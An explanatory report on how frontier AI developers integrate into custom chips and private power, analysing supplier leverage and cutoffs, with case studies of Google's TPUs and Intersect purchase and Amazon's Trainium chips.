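# Vertical integration of frontier AI developers into custom chips and private power

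## What an AI data center depends on, and what vertical integration means

Vertical integration means that a company takes over, through ownership or exclusive control, a stage of supply that it used to buy from others. Among frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, it has extended to chips and electricity. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have their own chip programs, and xAI runs gas turbines beside its data centers. The chips are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. A custom chip, which engineers often call an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is an accelerator that an AI company designs or commissions for itself instead of buying on the open market. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is an example.

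Developers usually integrate to lower costs and secure their supply, but integration may also change who can restrain them. A manufacturer, utility or government has outside leverage over a developer if it can change what the developer does by withholding, delaying or forbidding something the developer needs. A cutoff is the loss of a supply, whether caused by a firm's refusal, a government's order or a physical disruption such as an earthquake. How much outside leverage a company escapes by designing a chip or building a power plant depends on how many other parties it still needs to get from that chip or plant to a working rack of servers.

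### From a chip design to a server rack

An accelerator starts as an architecture, which is a plan of how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how they exchange data and how much memory sits beside them. Nvidia's engineers draw up this plan for its GPUs, and Google's engineers do so for its TPUs. The architecture must then be turned into a design that a factory can manufacture, and for custom chips a design-service firm such as Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek usually does much of that work. Broadcom's annual report for fiscal 2025 (*Form 10-K*) describes a platform of ready-made circuit blocks, including processor cores and high-speed data links, that customers combine with their own logic and with memory. Each finished chip follows one customer's specification. Broadcom also sells whole racks based on its custom accelerators.

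The engineers at both companies use electronic design automation software to simulate the circuit, check it for errors and lay out its billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA are the main suppliers. Marciniak (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a designer cannot easily change software because engineers have to qualify the tools, the circuit libraries and the factory's process specifications together. Once the layout is complete, the designer sends it to the factory, a step known as tape-out. In Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline*, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon says a company starting a design now would wait three years for silicon.

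The factory belongs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel are the alternatives. The foundry builds up circuits on silicon wafers, which can take more than a thousand steps, and then cuts the wafers into individual dies. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light and are made only by ASML of the Netherlands. This makes ASML a chokepoint, meaning a stage of supply with so few companies that one of them can block everyone downstream. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA supply most of the other equipment. Marciniak notes that a plant lacking one essential class of tool cannot make up for it with more of another. Nor can it make up for a lack of some inexpensive materials, such as the light-sensitive coatings that come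 mainly from Japanese firms.

A processor die also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed close to the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory in one module. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor die and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than conventional packaging allows, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC offers wafer processing, the masks that carry the circuit pattern, and packaging, so a customer often depends on it for several stages of production.

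Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the modules on boards, build the boards into servers, and assemble the servers into racks with network switches, optical links and cooling equipment. A missing switch or cooling unit can leave a rack of accelerators idle even after it has arrived.

Nvidia owns very little of this path. The *Business* chapter of its fiscal 2026 annual report lists TSMC and Samsung as its foundries, all three HBM makers as its memory suppliers, and outside contractors for assembly. A developer that replaces Nvidia's GPU with its own design may therefore still depend on all the same suppliers. Epoch AI places recent Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 in the same 3- to 5-nanometer range of manufacturing processes. Marciniak concludes that a buyer has to judge diversification stage by stage, since a second chip designer helps little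 if both designers use the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier.

### From fuel to the same rack

A megawatt is a million watts. A rack of Nvidia's recent high-end systems draws more than a tenth of that, so one megawatt can power only a handful of racks and their cooling.

In the United States, a data center's electricity most often comes from natural gas. A producer extracts the gas, a pipeline company such as Williams or Kinder Morgan carries it, and a turbine burns it to drive a generator. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries build most of the large turbines. The plant's owner may be a utility, an independent power company or the AI developer itself. Nuclear power requires uranium, which one set of companies mines and another enriches. A reactor operator such as Constellation then uses the finished fuel under a federal license. Wind and solar plants need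 no fuel, but Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they only shift the dependence to the silicon, rare earths, lithium and graphite in panels, magnets and batteries. China dominates the refining or processing of several of these materials.

A transformer next raises the voltage so that the power can travel long distances, and a second one near the data center lowers it again. Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy are among the large transformer makers. Inside the data center, switchgear and battery systems from companies such as Schneider Electric, Eaton and Vertiv pass the current to the racks. Before any power flows, the plant and the data center each need interconnection, meaning the approval and equipment required to join the grid. The local utility or regional grid operator studies whether existing lines can carry the extra load and what new equipment the connection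 requires. According to figures Akimitsu cites, a new generator in the United States typically waits about five years for interconnection.

Some developers avoid part of this route by using behind-the-meter power, which reaches a site directly instead of through the public grid. They still need a turbine, fuel and an operating permit.

Akimitsu measures most layers of the AI supply chain by how few companies or countries control them, but treats electricity as limited by physical equipment and the pace of approval. This is a fair description of a whole country's power supply, but it fits a single site less well, because a site usually has one utility and, if it burns gas, often one pipeline. Marciniak points out that a country can have enough electricity in total while a particular district has no spare line or substation to deliver it.

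### Degrees of control

A company can buy a part on the market, own the plant that makes it, or use one of several arrangements in between. Each of those arrangements leaves the supplier with a different way to refuse the buyer.

| Degree of control | What the developer holds | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Spot purchase | Goods at the current price | Refuse the next order |
| Long contract | A right to future deliveries on agreed terms | Break the contract and pay damages |
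| Prepaid or reserved capacity | A place in the production schedule | Stop the production line |
| Equity stake | Part of the profits, sometimes a vote | Overrule a minority shareholder |
| Exclusive design | A product that no rival can buy | Decline to manufacture it |
| Ownership and operation | The plant, its staff and its daily decisions | Nothing at this stage, though suppliers further upstream remain |

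Chip buyers commonly reserve capacity in advance. Nvidia tells its shareholders that it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure supply. TechSoda, a newsletter on the semiconductor industry, found in TSMC's filings that customers prepaid NT$291.1 billion in 2024 to reserve future capacity at TSMC's factories. These commitments bind the buyer as well as the supplier. Marciniak describes an Ohio electricity tariff that also binds very large data centers, with minimum monthly charges and exit fees over a term of up to twelve years.

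The Korea Times (2026) reported in May, citing people familiar with the matter, that large technology companies had offered to invest in new SK Hynix memory production lines and to pay for manufacturing tools. TrendForce's *Big Tech Reportedly Moves In on SK hynix* (2026) suggests that even supply agreements of three to five years may no longer be enough for these companies. SK Hynix had only received offers, and it was weighing them cautiously because it was concerned about becoming beholden to individual buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desperate SK hynix customers offer to buy its EUV machines*. A customer that paid for a production line would gain a claim on its output without having to learn how to make memory, because SK Hynix would still run the line.

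A developer with an exclusive chip design fully controls the design stage but can become more dependent on the foundry that manufactures the chip. Engineers lay out a chip for a particular foundry's process, and moving it to another foundry means repeating much of that work.

The electricity arrangement most easily mistaken for ownership is the power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output. Suppose a developer agrees to buy all the power from a distant reactor for twenty years at $60 per megawatt-hour. In a common financial form of the contract, the plant sells its power into the public market, and the two parties settle the difference between the market price and $60. If the market price is $45, the developer pays the plant's owner $15 per megawatt-hour, and if it is $75, the owner pays the developer $15. The data center draws its electricity from the local utility,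 so it keeps running when the reactor shuts down for repairs but loses power if the utility's substation fails, even while the reactor is running. The developer has fixed a price and perhaps helped to finance a plant, but the owner still holds the license, employs the operators and decides when the plant runs.

Any of these arrangements may exist only as an announcement. Announcing a power plant does not give a company any more electricity, although it may help the company negotiate with its utility.

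### Bargaining over price, and the power to stop

A supplier can use its position to charge a developer more, or to stop or slow the developer. The same supplier often has both powers, but integration can remove one without removing the other.

The economic case for integration is mostly about price. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies, each adding its own margin, charges more and produces less than a single integrated company. If a product costs 20 to make and the number of units buyers want is 100 minus the price, one company controlling the whole chain earns the most by charging 60, which sells 40 units for a profit of 1,600. If one monopolist supplies the product and another resells it, the supplier charges 60, the reseller charges 80, sales fall to 20 units and their combined profit is 1,200. A developer that designs its own accelerator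 removes Nvidia's margin but still pays the margins of the foundry, the memory makers and, in most cases, a design-service firm.

A modest custom-chip program may be enough to win a developer a discount from Nvidia. Rasgon told Axios that a buyer wants "something in my pocket" when negotiating with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. But if the developer bought nine-tenths of its accelerators from Nvidia, Nvidia could still halt most of its expansion by refusing to sell.

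How hard a price rise hits depends on how much of the product's cost the input accounts for. Akimitsu writes *C* for the unit cost of a product, *p* for the price of one input and *θ* for that input's share of the cost, and uses the standard result

∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = *θ*

A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about *θ* percent. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has a cost share close to zero, so even a steep price rise barely affects a chip's cost. But a chipmaker that cannot get any gallium cannot make the parts that require it. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from a chokepoint is the loss of the input and not its cost. That conclusion fits minerals well but not high-bandwidth memory, whose makers can hurt their customers by raising prices as well as by withholding supply. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up about two-thirds of component costs for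 the leading American accelerator designers at the end of 2025, so a 10 percent rise in its price would add nearly 7 percent to those costs.

Suppliers have their own reasons to keep delivering. Broadcom's five largest end customers account for about 40 percent of its revenue, and the company warns investors that losing any one of them could materially harm it. A government that orders a cutoff doesn't lose sales itself, though its country's industries may. Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in 2019 how a state with jurisdiction over a central point in an economic network can deny others access to it. China did this with gallium, requiring export licenses in 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024.

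### Goods that last and supplies that stop

An installed accelerator keeps working even if its maker never delivers another, but a data center needs a continuous supply of electricity, which it uses as the plant generates it.

A halt in chip production takes time to affect a data center. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If wafer production stopped today while packaging and memory supply continued, accelerators already past the wafer stage would keep arriving for months. After a year, the developer would still have its existing computing power, apart from a few failed units, but that computing power would have stopped growing. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used in AI training has doubled about every six months. If an equal rival's capacity grew at that rate for a year while the developer's stayed flat,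 the developer would end with a quarter of the rival's capacity. This comparison is rough because the estimate describes individual training runs, not whole fleets of chips.

A power cutoff does damage sooner than a chip cutoff but leaves the developer more ways to recover. A site that loses electricity shuts down at once or when its batteries and diesel run out, commonly within days. A gas turbine stops about as quickly if its pipeline supply is cut, unless the operator keeps another fuel on site. Over a year, though, the developer can move work to other data centers, rent generators or find another source of power. A utility's cutoff also affects only the sites it serves, while a foundry's affects every site where the developer planned to install new chips.

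How soon a supply cutoff reduces power output depends on the energy source. A reactor typically runs for eighteen months to two years between refuelings, so an interruption in uranium deliveries is more like a halt in chip deliveries than a gas cutoff. A ban on mineral exports would block new solar panels but leave existing ones working.

A chip factory lasts for years, and so do the chips it makes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, singles out manufacturing capacity for this reason, warning that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip supply chain and then withdraw with years of production ahead of it. Its factories would still need a steady supply of chemicals and spare parts, as well as regular visits from the toolmakers' engineers.

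### Four questions for each case

Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular chip program or power plant.

1. Which supplier lost its hold on the developer? A supplier that must now offer a discount has lost bargaining power. It has lost the power to stop the developer only if the developer could continue without it.
2. Which supplier gained a hold? A developer that leaves the grid for its own gas turbines depends less on its utility and more on a pipeline company and a turbine maker.
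3. What would a cutoff do after a day, and what would it do after a year? The answer depends on whether the supply is durable or continuous, on the stocks the developer keeps and on how long a replacement takes.
4. Which public authority can still say no? The authority may have jurisdiction over the chip, the power plant or the land, and it may be in a different country from the developer.

Refusals by public authorities vary in their effect. In April 2025 the United States government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a data center that Google planned in Santiago. Google withdrew the design and said a new proposal would use air cooling to save water. Marciniak reports that Ireland's energy regulator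 requires new data centers to provide generation or storage that matches the maximum power they request from the grid. A developer that builds its own power plant there may therefore be doing so to comply with regulation rather than to avoid it.

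## Google: its own chips and its own power developer

Google controls more of its own supply than any other frontier AI developer. Its engineers design the accelerators that train and run its Gemini models, the general-purpose processors that feed them data, and the networks and data centers around them. In March 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, bought Intersect, a developer of power plants. But Google owns no chip factory, and the Intersect purchase included no operating power plants.

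### From the first TPU to the eighth generation

Google started the TPU program because it expected to run short of computing power. Its engineers estimated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centers. The first TPU, which could run trained models but not train them, entered service in 2015. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy fetching those numbers from memory. The TPU had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that passed their results directly to their neighbors.

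The second generation, in 2017, could also train models, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. Later generations linked more chips together. The fourth used mirrors to steer light between racks, so operators could rearrange the links among 4,096 chips and route around broken ones. Ironwood, the seventh generation, linked 9,216 chips in 2025.

Google announced the eighth generation of its TPU in April 2026 and for the first time split it into two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference (running finished models). A single TPU 8t is much slower than Nvidia's best chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, it performs 12.6 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, against 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and uses an older type of high-bandwidth memory. Google compensates by linking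 more chips together. It connects 9,600 in one unit, called a pod, while Nvidia's current systems link at most 576 accelerators as closely.

Google added two more versions in November. TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, and TPU 8tx protects a customer's data and models while the chip is using them, as ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) explains. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in a single year. According to Google, it can rearrange a system quickly around an existing chip, but a new chip takes years to design and manufacture, so the four systems don't mean that Google can now replace a chip design within months. Google had moved both of the April chips to its own Axion processors, but Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that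 TPU 8tx goes back to an outside supplier, AMD, for its processors.

### Who designs and makes the chips

Google sets the specifications for its TPUs. Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that engineers sized the on-chip memory of TPU 8i to fit the record that a reasoning model keeps of the text it has already processed. They based the network's capacity on what training a model with trillions of parameters requires. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, helped design both eighth-generation chips. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) reports that the work had been under way for two years when Google announced the chips, and that it drew on DeepMind's predictions of bottlenecks in future models. A company that buys GPUs can ask Nvidia for such features,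 but Nvidia has to weigh the request against those of its other customers.

Broadcom was Google's only design partner for the TPU from 2015 until December 2025, when MediaTek joined the program. Tom's Hardware understands that Broadcom handles the training chip and MediaTek the inference chip. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimates that having two suppliers could cut the cost per chip by up to 30 percent. Broadcom keeps a role until at least 2031 under an agreement it disclosed in April. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google is adding more partners for a later generation.

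Google can use a second design firm to negotiate better prices sooner than it can rely on that firm to replace one that refuses to work. If Broadcom stopped work on the training chip, MediaTek would have to take over a design it had not laid out, which might take about two years, judging by the time spent on the eighth generation. TSMC manufactures both chips on its 3-nanometer process. MediaTek first reserved 20,000 wafers of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which TrendForce expected could grow to 150,000 by 2027.

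### AI-assisted chip design

Google also uses AI to design parts of the TPU. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges large blocks of memory on a chip. The system places the blocks one at a time on an empty layout. It then receives a score based on the length and crowding of the wires, and over many attempts it learns which placements score well. Google said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip's layouts in every TPU generation since 2020.

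Other engineers dispute how much better the method is. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, found that older optimization methods and a commercial tool often produced better layouts. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the training on earlier chips that Google had used and had given the system too little computing power.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, changes the circuits themselves. Gemini models propose changes to code, a program tests each version, and the models build on the best ones. Google reported that AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and that engineers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU. Both systems may save Google engineering time or chip area, but neither shortens the time TSMC takes to process a wafer.

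### How much of Google's AI runs on TPUs

Google has used TPUs for Gemini for years, so Nvidia could not stop work on Google's own models by refusing to sell it GPUs. Google's cloud business uses both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. *Google odhalil dva nové čipy pro AI*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, describes most of Google's cloud AI infrastructure as TPU-based but gives no figure, and Google does not publish one. Google also offers customers Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems on the same network that connects its TPUs. A customer whose software depends on Nvidia's chips might move to another cloud company if Google stopped offering them.

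TPUs had nearly 100 outside customers by November 2026, including other AI laboratories, trading firms and universities. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta has signed a rental agreement that could cover 500,000 to 800,000 chips by 2027 if its first tests go well. Anthropic has reserved several gigawatts of TPU capacity. Google has also moved to place TPUs in data centers it does not run. The Information reported in September 2025 that Google had agreed to put them in a New York data center used by Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. Two months later, it reported that Meta was discussing using TPUs in its own data centers from 2027.

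Google has more control over TPUs it rents out than over those it places in customers' buildings. It can take back a rented chip if it is willing to break the contract, but it would have much more trouble recovering one from a customer's building. Both kinds of customer help pay for each new design, but they also use up part of the supply that Google gets from TSMC.

### What Google bought with Intersect

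Vahdat calls power, alongside chip supply, a "binding constraint" on data centers. The eighth-generation TPUs do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood, so a site that replaced its Ironwood chips with them could at best double its computing before it needed more electricity.

Sheldon Kimber founded Intersect in 2016 to develop solar farms and batteries. In December 2024 the company agreed with Google and an investment firm, TPG Rise Climate, to build power plants beside data centers, and Google took a minority stake. A year later Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash and take on its debt. Power Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (2026) reports that Alphabet acquired Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of projects under development or construction.

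The deal excluded Intersect's operating plants in Texas and, Verdict reports, all of its California projects, operating or in development. Intersect had built up 2.2 gigawatts of solar capacity and 2.4 gigawatt-hours of batteries before the sale. Its other investors kept the excluded business and made it a separate company, IPX Power, according to PV Tech's *Google finalises Intersect acquisition to bring data centre power in-house* (2026).

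Google lost little by not acquiring the running plants, since such plants have often sold their output for years ahead. A power developer's unfinished projects come with land, permits and places in the interconnection queue, which a data center company may need years to obtain. Caroline Golin, Google's former global head of energy, said that owning a power developer would not have made sense five years earlier but did now, because there was "no way to procure the option on power" without owning it, according to Latitude Media. An independent developer can offer its next project to Microsoft or Amazon, but Google owns Intersect's projects and can decide later which data center to build beside each one.

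However, Google has also secured power quickly without owning the developer. *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, describes filings by the developer AES for an 850-megawatt data center in Texas, which Cleanview identifies as Google's. AES plans to connect the data center to 600 megawatts of solar and 945 megawatts of wind. A change in Texas rules allows a data center to share the grid connection of a neighboring power project, and Cleanview estimates that Google could open the site in 18 months instead of more than five years. Golin's claim is too strong as a general rule. Google could get power quickly from AES because AES had a suitable project and agreed to use it for Google. Buying Intersect removes the need for such an agreement.

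### The Meitner Energy Center

Google's first site with Intersect is in Haskell County, Texas, where the Quantum project has 640 megawatts of solar panels and 1.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Quantum was due to start operating in June 2026, soon after builders broke ground on the data center beside it. That month, the companies announced a larger site, the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle. Intersect (2026) describes a data center next to more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and batteries, with a "minority share" of its electricity coming from gas burned on site. Levin (2026), in *Google, Intersect Power Highlight Meitner Energy Center in Texas*, reports that the four planned buildings will need up to 840 megawatts and that work on them began in late 2025. His publisher, Industrial Info Resources, values the whole project at about $14 billion, but Google has not announced a cost.

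By buying Intersect, Google gained projects that were already under way. Meitner's solar and wind farms, for example, both had interconnection agreements well before Alphabet offered to buy the company. Intersect applied in August 2022 to connect the solar farm to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and signed an agreement in January 2024, according to Infrasure's *Meitner Solar (ERCOT-25INR0080)*. Infrasure's *Meitner Wind (ERCOT-26INR0113)* records the wind farm's agreement in April 2024.

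Google has not given a completion date. The proposed date in the interconnection filings is December 2027 for both the wind and solar farms, but Cleanview's estimates are later. Cleanview expects 500 megawatts of solar in April 2028, although the grid filing lists 703 megawatts. Its *Meitner Wind* lists 709 megawatts of wind for May 2028. The gas plant is also due in 2028. Global Energy Monitor's *Meitner Energy Center* lists 278 megawatts of Caterpillar engines for regular use and 49 megawatts for emergencies. Alphabet wholly owns the engines, and construction has not started.

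Even at full power all year, the regular gas engines would supply only 278 megawatts, about a third of the data center's maximum demand of 840 megawatts. If the solar farm averaged 30 percent of its capacity and the wind farm 40 percent, which are plausible rates for the Panhandle, Cleanview's figures imply that together they would average about 434 megawatts, just over half of the maximum demand. Google's promise that most of the power will be clean is therefore achievable, but with little to spare if the data center runs at full load.

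The averages also don't show how much the site would depend on the grid on a windless night, when the wind and solar farms would produce almost nothing. Even with the regular engines at full power, supply would be 562 megawatts short of the data center's maximum demand. Batteries could cover part of that for a few hours, and Google could pause some of the computing, but the rest would have to come from the grid. ServerNews' *Сначала энергия*, a Russian summary of a report by Data Center Knowledge, notes that even sites with their own generation need a connection to the transmission network.

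### Power that other companies own

Google signed contracts for more than 22 gigawatts of clean energy between 2010 and June 2026, according to Power Magazine. Quantum and Meitner together would add about two gigawatts that Google owns. In Texas alone, Google had contracted for more than 6.2 gigawatts by November 2025, and it has signed several large solar contracts there since. The projects below belong to other companies, and none was designed to supply a single Google site directly.

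| Supply | Size | Owner or developer | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos reactors | 50 MW at first, up to 500 MW in all | Kairos Power | First power planned for 2030, the rest by 2035 | Agreement signed in 2024; no power delivered yet |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | NextEra Energy | Restart planned for early 2029 | Closed in 2020; Google has agreed to buy power after the restart |
| Fervo geothermal, Nevada | 115 MW | Fervo Energy | State regulator approved the supply arrangement in May 2025 | Contracted |
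| Arkansas solar | 2,500 MW, with 2.9 GWh of batteries | Cypress Creek | Completion planned for 2029 | Agreement announced in July 2026 |

The two nuclear projects carry different risks. Kairos cools its reactors with molten salt instead of water and has not yet operated a commercial plant. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, will buy the power from the first reactor for Google and put it on its grid. Duane Arnold is an ordinary reactor that ran for more than 40 years, so its design is well understood, but NextEra has to repair and relicense it. Google agreed in October 2025 to buy power from the plant for 25 years, and a local electricity cooperative will buy the rest.

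Fervo drills into hot rock, fractures it and pumps water through the cracks to bring up heat. The local utility, NV Energy, buys the power and supplies it to Google under a special tariff. Fervo and Google agreed on another deal in 2026. Analysts at William Blair still see risks in building the first plants of their kind and connecting them to the grid (DiGangi, 2026, *Fervo-Google geothermal deal underscores baseload power scarcity, analysts say*). The Arkansas project, the largest of the four, uses more familiar technology, but it too will feed the regional grid (Johnson, 2026, *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project*).

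A delay at any of these plants would not interrupt Google's data centers, which draw their electricity from local utilities. Google has agreed with five of those utilities to reduce or move up to a gigawatt of demand when their grids are strained, which gives the utilities limited control over Google's computing.

### Who can still stop Google

Nvidia has lost the most leverage over Google. It can still hurt Google's cloud business by withholding GPUs, but Gemini would continue. Broadcom is no longer Google's only design partner and has lost some bargaining power, although a sudden refusal would still delay Google's next training chip. Independent power developers can no longer offer Intersect's projects to Google's competitors. At Meitner, the local utility will supply a smaller share of the electricity than it would at an ordinary data center, but the site will still need the grid on windless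 nights.

Google brought in MediaTek to weaken Broadcom's leverage over it, but this gave MediaTek leverage too. TSMC kept the leverage it already had over Google through Nvidia's chips. Meitner's gas engines will make Google depend on a gas supplier and on Caterpillar for parts, though the wind and solar farms will reduce how often Google needs the engines.

If TSMC stopped deliveries, Google's total computing power would eventually stop growing, as any developer's would, but Google would have a reserve that most developers lack in the TPUs it rents to outside customers. It could use those for Gemini instead, though it would break contracts and lose revenue. At Meitner, the site would lose up to 278 megawatts at once if the gas supply failed on a windless night, and could lose twice as much if the grid connection failed. Google could restore or replace either supply within a year.

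State regulators have already required another Google site in the Panhandle to disconnect from the grid in emergencies. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) describes a six-building campus that Google controls through a lease. The campus has 525 megawatts of approved grid load, which is offset for billing against the output of a 265.5-megawatt wind farm owned by another company. In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas ruled that the second of the site's two data centers must disconnect within 30 minutes when ERCOT orders it to in an emergency. The first was already under a similar order. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (White & Case, 2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the developers wanted a smaller obligation and warned that rapid shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission rejected both arguments and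 gave the developers no right to compensation.

That ruling applies to data centers that connect to power plants already registered with ERCOT by September 2025, so it may not cover Meitner, whose plants are new. But because Google owns those plants, it is directly responsible for their permits. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas environmental regulator to pause all permits related to data centers, which stopped approvals of gas plants built to supply them. The regulator began issuing permits again in November (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). Meitner's gas plant already had its air permit, issued in May according to Global Energy Monitor. Google's later projects may have to wait longer, because Gina Hinojosa, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised another pause until the state adopts stricter rules.

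## Amazon: Trainium chips and nuclear supply

Like Google, Amazon designs its own AI chips, but it uses them mainly to serve customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It still buys Nvidia GPUs by the million. For electricity, it has relied mostly on contracts with power plant owners. Its attempt to run a data center directly from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant tested how private such a supply can be when the plant is also connected to the public grid.

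### Annapurna Labs and the Trainium line

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip start-up, in 2015. Annapurna's engineers first worked on Nitro, a family of cards that handle networking and security, freeing a server's main processor to run customers' programs. Graviton, a general-purpose processor, followed in 2018, and Inferentia, an accelerator for running trained models, in 2019. Peter DeSantis, who oversees Amazon's chips and AI models, said in September 2026 that each step began with a problem customers had brought to AWS (Amazon, 2026).

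Trainium, which can train models as well as run them, reached customers in 2022. Amazon released Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. In December 2025, it also moved Annapurna out of AWS into a separate organization under DeSantis. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) traces Amazon's plan to sell chips to other companies back to that change.

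In December 2026 Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a chip that speeds up decode, the stage of inference in which a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Decode mostly needs fast memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. The earlier stage, prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, mostly needs arithmetic, which Trainium3 does well. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Amazon's own model, Ergo, peaks at 2,200 tokens a second when the two chips share the work, compared with 400 on Trainium3 alone. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token. At one byte each, producing 2,200 tokens a second one after another would mean reading 121 terabytes of parameters every second. Customers can use the combination only in a limited preview.

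Trainium3SR keeps its data in SRAM, fast memory on the processor die, and Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) notes that it needs no high-bandwidth memory. Amazon therefore needs less memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for this chip. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit and is made on the same wafers as the processor, so the design uses more of the foundry's capacity for each gigabyte.

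Amazon plans to put the first Trainium4 systems into service in the second half of 2027. It expects the chip to perform ten times as many low-precision operations as Trainium3, up from the sixfold gain it projected in 2025. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026) reports that Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, attributes part of the increase to AI agents that ran hundreds of experiments on one important circuit and made it 30 percent more energy efficient. Annapurna, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary, still works with Alchip, an outside design-service firm in Taiwan.

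### What Amazon's chip figures count

Amazon usually reports its chip revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled to a full year. The figures it gave in 2026 don't all cover the same products.

| Month in 2026 | Amazon's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over $10 billion a year | Trainium and Graviton |
| April | Over $20 billion a year | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
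| April | About $50 billion a year | What the business would earn if it sold the year's chips outright, including to AWS |
| April | Over $225 billion | Customers' commitments to spend on Trainium in future years |
| July | Over $25 billion a year | The custom chip business |

Amazon left Nitro out of its February figure but included it in April. Chip revenue grew by nearly 40 percent in the first quarter, which would raise the run rate from $10 billion to about $14 billion. Adding Nitro may explain much of the remaining gap, although Amazon gave the February figure only as "over $10 billion", so the starting point may have been higher. The July figure comes from *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). None of the run rates separates Trainium from the other chips, so they don't show how much Amazon earns from AI accelerators alone.

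The $50 billion figure is an estimate of the revenue Amazon would have recorded if it had sold its chips instead of renting them out. It is higher because a company that sells a chip records all the revenue at once, while one that rents it out records the revenue over the chip's life. Suppose Amazon could sell a chip for $25,000 or rent it out for $10,000 a year. The sale would bring in more revenue in the first year, but five years of rent would bring in twice as much in total.

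The $225 billion measures demand for Trainium, not chips delivered or money received. Trainium's largest customers are Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent the chips by the gigawatt. If either ran short of money or moved its work elsewhere, Amazon might have trouble collecting the full amount.

### Why a sold-out chip can't replace Nvidia's

In April 2026 remarks published by Amazon, chief executive Andy Jassy said that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that customers had taken nearly all of Trainium3 and already reserved much of Trainium4. He also said that Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, does most of its inference on Trainium. These customers have accepted an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs, which gives Amazon some independence. Nvidia could not shut down Bedrock by refusing to sell to Amazon, and it has to consider Trainium when it sets prices.

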